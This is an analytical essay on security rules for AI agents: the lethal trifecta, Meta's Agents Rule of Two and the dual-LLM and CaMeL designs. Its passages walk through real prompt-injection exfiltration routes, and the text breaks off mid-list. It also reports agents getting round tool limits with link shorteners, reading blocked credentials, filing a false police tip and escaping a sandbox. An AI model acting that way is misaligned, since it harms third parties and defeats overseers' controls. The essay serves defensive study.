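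Formal analysis is still unusual elsewhere. Basin and colleagues write that standards bodies such as the IETF and IEEE do not routinely use formal methods, partly because the tools require so much expertise. Many successful analyses have depended on the tools' own developers. The *Usable Formal Methods Research Group UFMRG* page of the IRTF, the IETF's sister organisation for research, likewise describes formal verification as not yet widely used in the IETF.

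Even the formal analysis of TLS has had gaps. Besides certificates and pre-shared keys, TLS lets parties prove their identity with a raw public key. *Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS* (2024) points out that earlier work had examined this option less thoroughly than the other two. A ProVerif analysis then showed that it was vulnerable to misbinding, in which one party is wrong about whom it is communicating with.

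### What the proofs still leave out

Some of the worst TLS flaws were in products rather than in the protocol, as Kr00k was in Wi-Fi chips. Heartbleed was a memory error in OpenSSL that no model of the handshake would contain. In the 2018 talk *Protecting TLS 1.3 from Legacy Vulnerabilities*, Bhargavan listed other ways deployed TLS fails, including unsafe combinations of features and outdated cryptography that is still enabled. Attackers often exploit several of these weaknesses together.

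Researchers can also verify code. RefTLS was an early step toward this for TLS 1.3, and the tutorial for the programming language F\* now includes *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*. But even verified code may leak secrets through a side channel, such as the time a calculation takes. Basin and colleagues note that a verified TLS 1.2 implementation from 2013 did not account for timing leaks, and that its developers said ruling them out would need different tools.

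A more basic difficulty is knowing what to prove. Basin and colleagues observe that designers rarely write down everything they expect of a protocol. According to the minutes of an IETF (2025) meeting on formal methods, for example, analysts working on attestation were unsure about "weak agreement", one of the authentication properties Lowe defined. It means that if Alice completes a run with Bob, then Bob has been running the protocol with Alice, although they may disagree about the data they exchanged. The analysts thought they might need a property linking two kinds of authentication instead, and they asked for help. They still have to use informal judgement to choose the property that a prover will check.

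## The lethal trifecta as an argument

The best-known safety rule for AI agents fits in a sentence and has no formal model behind it. In June 2025 Willison warned that an attacker can steal data through any agent that combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

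He called this combination the lethal trifecta. His rule is easy to reconstruct as an argument, although he did not lay it out as one. *P* stands for private data, *U* for untrusted content and *E* for external communication.

1. To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs *P*, *U* and *E*: something to take, a way to give the model instructions, and a way to get the data out.
2. A model may follow any instruction in the content it reads, and nobody knows how to prevent this reliably.
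3. Warning: an agent with *P*, *U* and *E* is open to theft.
4. Assurance: an agent that lacks *P*, *U* or *E* is safe from such theft.

The warning depends on premise 2, because an agent with all three properties would do no harm if its model ignored instructions from strangers. The assurance depends only on premise 1. If theft requires all three properties, removing any one of them prevents it, even if the model follows every instruction it reads. This makes the assurance attractive, since the builder does not have to trust the model.

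Premise 1 is almost true by definition if its terms are broad enough. "External communication" has to cover every way data can get out, just as "send" had to in the email builder's claim. But the broader a term is, the harder it is to show that a particular agent lacks that property. If a builder reads the terms narrowly, it is easy to show that the agent lacks one of the properties, but premise 1 may then be false.

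Willison's article states the warning. That September he came closer to the assurance, writing in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* that cutting off one of the three "legs" is the only way to reliably prevent "that class of attacks". Others have dropped the limit to one class of attacks. The agent-security company Blue41 sums up the rule in a blog post as "Any two individually are benign", though the same post then explains why two can be dangerous. Willison's article never says that any two are benign.

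### Evidence for the warning

Premise 2 has held up so far. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

As evidence for the warning, Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. He adds three from the weeks before he wrote. One involved a connector released by GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector lets an agent work with a user's public and private projects. Two researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, posted a bug report containing hostile instructions in a public project. When the owner asked the agent to look at the bug reports, it read the owner's private projects and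 published information about them in a public proposal for a code change. This connector alone supplied all three properties. Willison had been more worried about users who combine several connectors, each harmless by itself.

A case from January 2026 resembles the email assistant that cannot send mail. The AI assistant in Superhuman, an email program, could summarise recent messages. According to Willison, one hostile email caused it to reveal the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones. The data leaked through a request for an image. Superhuman allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites also hosted online forms that store whatever anyone sends them.

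These cases are good evidence that agents with all three properties can be exploited, because each one is an actual agent that leaked data. It is hard to estimate from them how often such leaks happen, because Willison collects successful attacks and nobody keeps a matching list of agents that resisted. Most of the attackers were also researchers who reported what they found. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to such an attack, and in May 2026 he was still waiting for the large disaster he expected.

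### Why 95% is a failing grade

If the danger comes from hostile instructions, an obvious response is to filter them out and keep all three properties. Willison rejects this because security depends on the worst case. Suppose a filter stops each attempt with probability *q*, and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − *q*ⁿ

With *q* = 0.95, the chance of at least one success passes one half at the 14th attempt. With *q* = 0.99 it takes 69 attempts, still a trivial number of emails. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula suggests, while a filter that recognises a whole family of attacks may stop every variant. Microsoft already had such a filter in front of Copilot when researchers found the flaw they disclosed in June 2025, and the researchers got past it by rewording their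 email.

Willison was replying to an article in *The Economist*, which had argued that AI engineers should imitate the bridge builders of Victorian England, who built with large margins because they could not rely on the quality of their iron. Willison agrees that engineers should think this way about unreliable models, but not about security, because attackers search for flaws rather than leaving them to turn up at random. Anderson and Needham made the same distinction between Murphy's computer and Satan's.

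Many published defences later failed when testers adapted their attacks to them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper Willison wrote about, is named after this problem.

Newer models have nevertheless become much harder to trick. In a public challenge in 2026, about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant built by Fernando Irarrázaval, trying to make it reveal a secret, and all failed. In August, Anthropic published a test of "auto mode" in its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a separate model reviews each action before it runs. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts across 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models. One member of the Claude Code team suggested Anthropic should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

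Those 720 attempts were variations on 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can use a different one. The same result from a random sample of all future attacks would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence, which would be impressive for a filter. Willison said he would love to believe Anthropic but wanted more independent confirmation. He also suggested that an attacker could use a malicious software package, and he did not see how any version of auto mode could stop that kind of attack.

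### Taking one property away

Willison's alternative is to remove a property, and he considers external communication the easiest to remove, because an agent that can read but not send is still useful. Several companies had already tried to restrict it when researchers found a way around the restriction. Willison describes these three, among others:

| Agent | Restriction | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce (September 2025) | Images load only from approved domains | One approved domain had expired, so the researchers registered it themselves |
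| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent (January 2026) | Web traffic goes only to approved domains | The list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can also have an account |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork (May 2026) | The agent may email only the user's own inbox without approval | When the user opens such an email, it can load images from outside sites |

All three restrictions ran in ordinary software, as they should. They failed because the builder's idea of "outside" was too narrow. The Salesforce restriction had also become outdated, since its list was presumably sound until the domain expired.

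Willison made a similar mistake himself. In September 2025 Anthropic gave Claude a tool that fetches web pages. According to the documentation Willison reviewed, the tool would open only addresses that already appeared in the conversation, never one that Claude composed. This blocks the usual way of stealing data, in which the model writes private data into a web address and then visits it. Willison tried the version in the consumer app and concluded that "you can't use that tool as a data exfiltration mechanism".

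Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the design. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Claude could not write its own message to an attacker, but a hostile site could offer it many links, and the site's owner could learn something from which ones it followed. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer this way. The documentation Willison had reviewed ten months earlier included the permission to follow such links. Anthropic removed the permission and said it had already found the problem internally.

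OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, goes further. It limits outgoing requests with fixed rules instead of relying on a model to decide what is safe. Willison liked it for that reason, though he pointed out that its existence implies weaker protection in ChatGPT's default settings. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was not meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful. OpenAI also warns that hostile content can still affect ChatGPT's behavior and the accuracy of its answers.

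Private data can be just as hard to take away. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, used another agent to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on its GitHub page. The sorting agent had no access to the most valuable private data, the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. But it shared a cache with the automated process that published those versions. Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could use the cache to get from the sorting agent to the publishing process, as Willison recounted in March 2026. Cline was slow to respond to Khan's report, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version of its product. That version only installed an extra program on users' machines, but the attacker could have done far worse. The rule is about "your agent", and here no single agent had everything the attack needed.

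### Four borderline cases

Whether an agent has two or all three properties of the lethal trifecta often depends on how the builder interprets the words that describe them. The naming rule for protocols had the same weakness, since a reviewer first had to decide whose identity was essential to a message.

An agent that cannot make web requests and only displays text can still leak private data if the user clicks a link whose address contains that data. Willison counts this as external communication. That is the right reading if the purpose is to prevent theft, but it means that the ability to communicate externally depends on the agent, the screen and the person together. A builder who looks only at the agent's list of tools will miss it. A chat program that turns web addresses into links provides this ability by default.

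Willison describes private data mainly as something that tools provide, but people also type confidential information into their prompts, and the model receives the prompt in the same input as the web pages it reads. By July 2026 Willison was counting an assistant's memories of past conversations as private data. A prompt that describes a medical problem or an unannounced merger should count too. An agent with no access to files or email may therefore still have information worth stealing.

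The prompt can also be untrusted, because developers often paste outside text into what the model receives as the user's message, and sometimes the user is the attacker. In June 2026 Willison passed on reports that people had taken over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to add a new email address to the accounts. He thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, because nobody had hidden anything.

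Most companies would treat a file written by a colleague as trusted content, but the colleague may have drafted it with an assistant that read something hostile. Håkon Måløy showed in July 2026 that hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot for Word copy them into the new document. That document could then affect the next person who used it as a source, even if the attacker's original file was no longer present. Microsoft had 144 days' notice and, as of Willison's report, had no fix for the whole class of attack. Whether a file can be trusted therefore depends on where every part of its text came from, which its author may not know.

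An agent that saves notes between sessions can also save an attacker's instructions. Suppose it reads hostile web pages on Monday without access to private data, then on Tuesday handles private data and sends messages without reading anything new. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, but the notes carry Monday's content into Tuesday's session. Any rule that counts properties within a session, as Meta's Agents Rule of Two does, can miss this. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that one of four attacks on agents that research teams published within ten days in July 2026 used poisoned memory.

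Stored text can contain odd instructions that no outsider wrote. Agents summarise their own work when their context window is nearly full. OpenAI found that a model in training had added a passage to its summary telling itself that it did not answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI observed no change in the model's behaviour afterwards and said such cases were extremely rare.

Premise 1 is true only if the three properties are read broadly, and most useful agents then have all three. The warning therefore applies almost everywhere, and few builders can claim the assurance.

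### Damage without theft

Even an agent that truly lacks one of the trifecta's properties is safe only from data theft. Blue41 points out that security has traditionally had three aims: confidentiality (keeping data private), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the system running). The lethal trifecta concerns only confidentiality.

Blue41's example is an insurer's agent that reads claims and can approve payments. A claimant hides instructions in a document, and the agent pays money the insurer does not owe, without leaking any confidential data. Hostile text could instead make the same agent send endless requests to a service that charges per request, which would run up a bill and lock out people with real claims. Blue41 sells software that monitors agents, so it benefits if customers think the rule is incomplete, but its examples do not depend on its product.

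It proposes to replace external communication with a broader category, the "consequential sink", which covers any tool that affects the world by sending, writing, paying, deleting or using up a resource. The danger is any path from untrusted input to such a tool without an adequate check. Data theft is the case where the path also involves private data. The broader version covers the insurance fraud, but it cannot give a quick yes or no, because almost any agent worth deploying can do something consequential. Someone has to decide which actions matter and what counts as an adequate check.

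In Willison's defence, he offered the rule as advice to users, not as a complete account of agent safety. His article opens by addressing "a user of LLM systems that use tools", and the harm he describes is data theft. He presents the trifecta as one example of prompt injection. He directs developers to other work on safer designs, but says that this work does not help people who mix and match tools themselves. Those people can already follow the advice to avoid a dangerous combination.

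Willison also did not treat an agent with only two of the three elements as safe in practice. When researchers attacked a connector for the database service Supabase in July 2025, he noted that a read-only setting would remove the route for sending data out. He still wrote of an "enormous risk" with that setting on, and wanted Supabase to warn its users much more explicitly. The criticism that the rule ignores payments and deletions therefore applies less to Willison than to a builder who cites the rule as proof that a product is safe.

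### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effect.

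On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages in an automated test, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up.

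This agent read untrusted pages and could send text to strangers, but its task required no private data. By a simple count it had two of the three properties, so someone applying the assurance carelessly would have passed it. Its written instructions failed the same way as the restrictions in the table above, because their author had listed only the harmful actions that came to mind.

The link-shortening cases are a bigger problem for the assurance, even in its narrow form. When a builder removes external communication by limiting a tool, the argument depends on the assumption that only an attacker would look for a way around the limit. Claude looked for one during ordinary work. Google's coding agent Antigravity did something similar in November 2025, although there the goal came from hostile text. Its file-reading tools were blocked from opening a file of credentials, so the model used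 a general command to read it.

In August 2026, nineteen days after writing about the 720 failed attempts against auto mode, Willison reported an attack that used no injected instruction. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, arranged for Claude Code to download and unpack some files and then run its own code. One of the unpacked files was hostile, and the computer automatically ran it when Claude ran that code. Rehberger put the success rate at 80%. In a few runs, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt.

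A reader pointed out that Claude had never obeyed a malicious instruction, and Willison agreed that this was not classic prompt injection, calling it a "confused environment attack" instead. The agent still had the three properties, so the warning was correct. But the reasoning behind it did not cover this case, because premise 2 is about models that follow instructions in what they read, and a model that ignored every such instruction could still have run the file. Trajectory Labs had tested only prompt injection, so its result could not have revealed the problem.

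### How current guidance draws boundaries

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams published in August, does not count properties. It asks how much harm an agent could do before something outside the agent stops it, and defines three quantities:

- The *reachable surface* is everything the agent can read or use, along with what it can do there and where it can send things.
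- The *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible after security controls have done their work.
- The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make another decision.

For an email assistant with no tool for sending mail, the reachable surface is the whole mailbox, the user's screen and every site from which that screen loads images. If an image request can carry data, the maximum completed effect is the theft of any email in the mailbox, because images load without anyone's approval. If the screen shows no outside images or links, the maximum effect may be only a misleading answer. Working this out takes longer than checking for three properties, but it makes the builder define "cannot send anything out."

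The guide contains a partial version of the lethal trifecta, without *U*. It tells teams to test capabilities in combination, and warns that access to sensitive data (*P*) together with the ability to send externally (*E*) "creates a disclosure path". It leaves out *U* because one of its principles is to assume that everything an agent reads is untrusted, so teams no longer need to decide whether the colleague's file and the stored memory count as untrusted. The guide also calls for controls that hold when an agent is "mistaken or manipulated", which covers accidents like the false tip as well as attacks.

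In one of its examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. There is no attacker and no data is stolen. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, so each check passes. But renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require separate approval for a new commitment.

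The guide takes a similar view of filters to Willison's. A model that reviews actions may flag doubtful ones, but such checks "should never be the only protection" against effects that must not happen automatically. Fixed controls should be as close as possible to what they protect, such as a payment limit in the payment system. The guide also recommends repeating the review when a connector changes, because an update may let a read-only connector write. After beating auto mode, Rehberger similarly advised running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

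OpenAI's guide reports no tests of its own advice, and its heavy reliance on human approval looks shaky. In a study that Anthropic published with its auto mode results, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that regularly asked for permission and, partway through, asked to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was promoting auto mode as a replacement for such requests. Willison still found the result believable, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop reading. OpenAI recommends asking for approval only when it matters, and showing the reviewer what the action will do and where its effects will go.

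## Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. On October 31, 2025, Meta published a rule with the same structure that also covers agents tricked into doing damage. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is addressed to developers, who should follow it until research finds a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

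- *A*: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- *B*: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- *C*: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. A new session begins when the model starts again with an empty context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not act autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide "another reliable means of validation".

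The stated aim of Meta's rule is to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection. For example, it requires supervision for the insurer's agent that a claimant tricks into approving a payment, because the agent reads untrusted documents, has access to a payment system and can move money. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule's broader scope because he thought the trifecta's one problem was that it covered only data theft.

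### Chromium's rule

Meta borrowed the name from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's rule dates from 2019, and *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. More than two months before Meta's post, Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, passed on a reader's remark that the rule resembled the trifecta.

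Unsafe languages such as C and C++ let a faulty program write to memory it should not touch. If such a program opens a malicious image, a bug may let the attacker run commands with all of the program's privileges. Programmers can prevent this by using a safer language, moving the code into a sandbox, or accepting data only from a source they have verified. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that is written in an unsafe language, runs outside a sandbox, and accepts data from unverified sources.

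Chromium's rule resembles Meta's mostly in form. An unsafe language is a defect that programmers can remove without losing anything users want. For instance, Chromium replaced a C++ parser with one in Rust that does the same job. But removing any of Meta's three properties makes an agent less useful.

The language model is the closest thing to an unsafe language in an agent, because it can treat hostile data as commands, and an agent cannot do without it. If the model counts as an unsafe language, an agent that reads untrusted text already has two of Chromium's three properties and should have no high privileges. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* is nearly as strict. It tells developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output.

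Chromium's terms are also easier to check than Meta's, which are explained mostly by example in the case of "untrustworthy" and "sensitive". A reviewer can see which language a file is written in. A source counts as trustworthy only if software can prove cryptographically that the data comes from a company the developers trust. Chromium lists its exceptions and acknowledges existing violations, such as network code on Windows that runs outside a sandbox by default.

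Google let its own browsing agent have all three properties instead of limiting it to two. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes an agent that reads untrusted pages, can use sites where the user is logged in, and can click and type. A second model, which has no access to the pages, reviews each action. Other checks limit which sites the agent can use, and it is supposed to get the user's confirmation before buying anything or sending a message. These confirmations resemble Meta's fallback.

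### The email assistant with two properties

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that can read incoming mail, search the whole inbox and send replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes three ways to stop this attack. Each removes one property and depends on an unstated assumption.

With only *B* and *C*, the assistant processes email only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This assumes that trusted senders stay trustworthy, but an attacker may take over a friend's account, or the friend may unknowingly forward something hostile. Even cryptographic proof of which account sent a message does not show who wrote the text.

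In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested an attack of this kind on a team of agents that handles a small firm's payments. The email came from a supplier's usual address, as if someone had taken over the supplier's mailbox, so a filter based on the sender's address would have let it through. The email contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. An agent did so in 7 of 40 runs. No money went to the wrong account, because the team had already approved each invoice with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. The agents used gpt-4o-mini, an old model, and a current one might have resisted more often.

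With only *A* and *C*, the assistant has no access to anything sensitive. The safety argument depends on its sandbox holding nothing worth stealing or damaging. An assistant that reads real mail can hardly meet this condition, because a message from a stranger can be both untrusted and private. Meta's example is a test environment for training, so it doesn't show how to manage a real inbox safely. Meta also describes a web research assistant that gets little private information "beyond the initial prompt", but the prompt may itself contain a secret. The assistant must also be unable to escape the sandbox. Alhindi cites a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in its only permitted exit.

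With only *A* and *B*, the assistant can send new email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Limiting email to trusted recipients is a weak safeguard if their email program loads outside images. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had this weakness even though it could write freely only to its own user. Requiring a check assumes that the approver reads the draft. When the rule appeared, a commenter on the forum Hacker News predicted that busy approvers would "rubber stamp everything".

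Data published nine months later support the commenter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but in the experiment where testers faced one clearly dangerous command, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to pay more attention when asked about the whole task.

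An approver may also be unable to tell what a request will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not explain the action's effects. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. It also matters whether a person approves an exact message or only the use of a tool, as Dongol (2026) has since proved for model agents in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*.

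### From "Safe" to "Lower risk"

Meta illustrated the rule with three overlapping circles under the heading "Choose Two". According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the original diagram marked every overlap of two circles "Safe" and the centre "Danger".

Willison wrote on November 2 that he liked the rule "a lot", then objected in an update to the label on the overlap of *A* and *C*. He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private or sensitive systems. He saw no neat fix, because an exception for one pair would make the rule less simple.

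Willison posted the same objection on Hacker News (item 45794245). Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta who co-wrote the rule, replied that *B* covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without *B* can change things and communicate, "but not with any systems that matter". He also called the concern about the word "safe" "100% valid". He wrote that the rule was meant as "a minimum bar" and did not describe a sufficient level of security. Meta changed the label to "Lower risk".

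Ayzenberg's explanation of *B* answers much of Willison's objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. If *B* includes every system that matters, an agent without *B* is harmless almost by definition, but the builder has to work out which systems matter. Builders who apply the lethal trifecta have the same difficulty with "external communication".

Ayzenberg also limited "systems that matter" to those with critical security consequences for the agent's user, which leaves out harm to other people. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, it harmed the police. Meta's web research assistant is allowed to fill in forms on any site, so a hostile page could get the assistant to send a similar tip without breaking the rule. Willison's objection therefore still holds when the victim is someone other than the user.

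### How much Meta claims for the rule

Meta writes that following the rule reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically." That word makes sense where ordinary software removes a property, but not for a list of trusted friends or a person who approves drafts, both of which Meta offers as ways to follow the rule.

Meta acknowledges that the rule is not enough to protect against agents' mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges, spam or help given to attackers. It also does not address less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail, for instance if a user "blindly" confirms a warning. Developers should therefore add other defences and follow established principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs.

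Meta also admits that human approval is disruptive or ineffective for some background tasks, and hopes that other AI systems can eventually do the supervising. Anthropic has built one such supervisor, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped improve it, the classifier missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks, down from 12%. Apollo designed those attacks to find weaknesses, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use. Meta does not say how few misses would make a check "reliable", and without a number a builder can call almost any classifier reliable.

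The post relaxes the limit in one way. Meta says that an agent can safely switch from one pair of properties to another within a session. In its example, an agent starts with *A* and *C* to use the internet, then gains access to internal systems (*B*) and permanently loses the ability to communicate. The agent has all three properties over the course of the session, but never at the same time. Meta reasons that an attack has to go through *A*, *B* and *C* in that order, so blocking the last step stops it.

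Meta leaves out the details "for brevity" and tells readers to infer when a switch is safe. The details matter because the hostile text stays in the model's input after the switch. Property *C* also includes changing state, but in the example Meta mentions only disabling communication. If the agent can still write to internal systems, it could delete or alter records there on an attacker's instructions.

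### Teams of agents

By autumn 2026 the rule had entered technical guidance. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) is a security framework for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. One of its design principles, a version of the rule, is that a session should not combine untrusted input, sensitive access and external communication without human approval. The framework does not rely on this principle alone, and also requires every control to hold even if an attacker has complete control of the agent.

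A more serious criticism than the one about the diagram is that a team of agents can break Meta's rule even when each agent follows it. Alhindi's payments team has five agents. The email agent has only *A*, because it can only read the inbox. The other four have *B* and *C* but cannot read email. But the email agent passes text to the invoice agent, which passes it to the coordinator and writes notes in a ledger that the approval and payment agents read.

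Alhindi proposes a check for the whole team. Let *R*(*A*) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and let *R*(*B*) be the same for private data. The team breaks the rule if

there is an agent *x* in *R*(*A*) ∩ *R*(*B*) that has property *C*.

Four of the five agents meet this condition. In tests, the hostile note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, including the seven in which it changed the supplier's bank details.

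To fix this, the team replaced the email agent with a small program containing no language model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discards the rest. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. Chromium similarly recommends converting a complicated file into a simple format inside a sandbox before privileged code handles it. Extracting fields works for invoices because the team needs only four of them, but it doesn't work for an agent that has to summarise a customer's message.

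The team check depends on an accurate map of who can pass text to whom. Alhindi could take this map from the configuration the operating system enforces. But in most agent deployments, permissions are scattered across access tokens, files, network rules and program code, so a builder would first have to assemble the map by hand.

### A correction within days

Critics corrected a mistake in the diagram within a few days, without special tools. By contrast, Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol came seventeen years after the protocol, and KRACK came twelve years after the WPA2 proof. A rule that fits in a few lines attracts many reviewers, including people who would never read a proof. Meta publicly conceded the mistake, which also counts in the rule's favour.

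The mistaken "Safe" label in Meta's diagram was easy to catch because one counterexample was enough to refute it. Its replacement, "Lower risk", is more accurate but harder to test, because a single incident cannot refute it. After Lowe repaired the Needham–Schroeder protocol, he could rerun the model checker to confirm that the attack was gone, but Meta had no similar check to rerun after changing the label.

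The correction also spread unevenly. Conffab's November 4 summary still describes the old diagram, and the newsletter edition of Willison's post includes his praise but not his objection. Ayzenberg's phrase "minimum bar" appears in a forum comment but not in Meta's post, which still uses "deterministically". A builder who reads only Meta's post could reasonably take the rule as an assurance.

The problem with teams of agents has lasted longer. In the same Hacker News discussion, a commenter complained that Meta had ignored how untrusted input spreads, since anything an agent writes after reading it becomes untrusted too. Willison replied that he valued the rule "purely as a communication tool". About a year later, Alhindi demonstrated how this spread affects a team. Meta's rule still counts the properties of one agent in one session.

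## From the dual-LLM pattern to CaMeL

Under both the lethal trifecta and Meta's rule, a builder must give up a useful property or put a person in charge. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had earlier tried to preserve an assistant's abilities by dividing the work between two language models. Two years later, researchers found a gap in his design and built a successor, CaMeL, which they describe as provably secure.

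In Willison's pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, runs the tools and stores anything untrusted in variables. The privileged model sees only the variables' names. Willison's example is a request to summarise the latest email:

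1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the quarantined model the actual text and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show the user VAR2.

If the email contains hostile instructions, the quarantined model may follow them, but it can only write a bad summary. The privileged model can delete the user's mail, but it never reads the instructions. The argument for safety is that a stranger cannot give orders to a model that never sees the stranger's text. This argument does not depend on any model recognising an attack.

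Willison called the dual-LLM pattern "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and unpleasant to use. He warned that a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would defeat its protection. He also pointed out that users might paste hostile text into their own requests, and that an attacker could use a misleading summary to trick them into copying private data to the attacker's site.

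### A correct plan with the wrong address

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues identified a problem that was not on Willison's list. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model sensibly plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it.

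No text in the notes can change that plan. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find Bob's address, and an instruction planted there may make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller then sends the document to the attacker, using the tool the privileged model chose, at the planned step.

Programmers distinguish control flow, which is the choice and order of a program's steps, from data flow, which is the movement of values between them. Willison's pattern protects the control flow but lets an attacker corrupt the data. The informal argument for the Needham–Schroeder protocol similarly overlooked where a secret would go next. Willison's example could not have exposed the problem, because its last step only shows text to the user. A request in which a tool acts on the quarantined model's output is enough to show the problem, without any special software.

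Willison accepted the criticism at once and added a note to his 2023 post. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), he called the flaw "new-to-me". He praised CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and admitted he liked it partly because it built on his own work.

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models and adds a way to track data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

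1. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step. The program can call the quarantined model to extract a value in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
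4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Tags are useful only if they follow the data. If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, a cautious tracker applies the rules

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A summary of two files therefore counts as untrusted if either file does, and only people who may read both files may read the summary. Computer scientists call this information-flow control and have studied it since the 1970s.

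For the request about Bob's document, the privileged model would write a program along these lines:

1. *notes* = the latest meeting notes
2. *address* = Bob's email address, which the quarantined model extracts from *notes*
3. *name* = the document's name, which the quarantined model also extracts from *notes*
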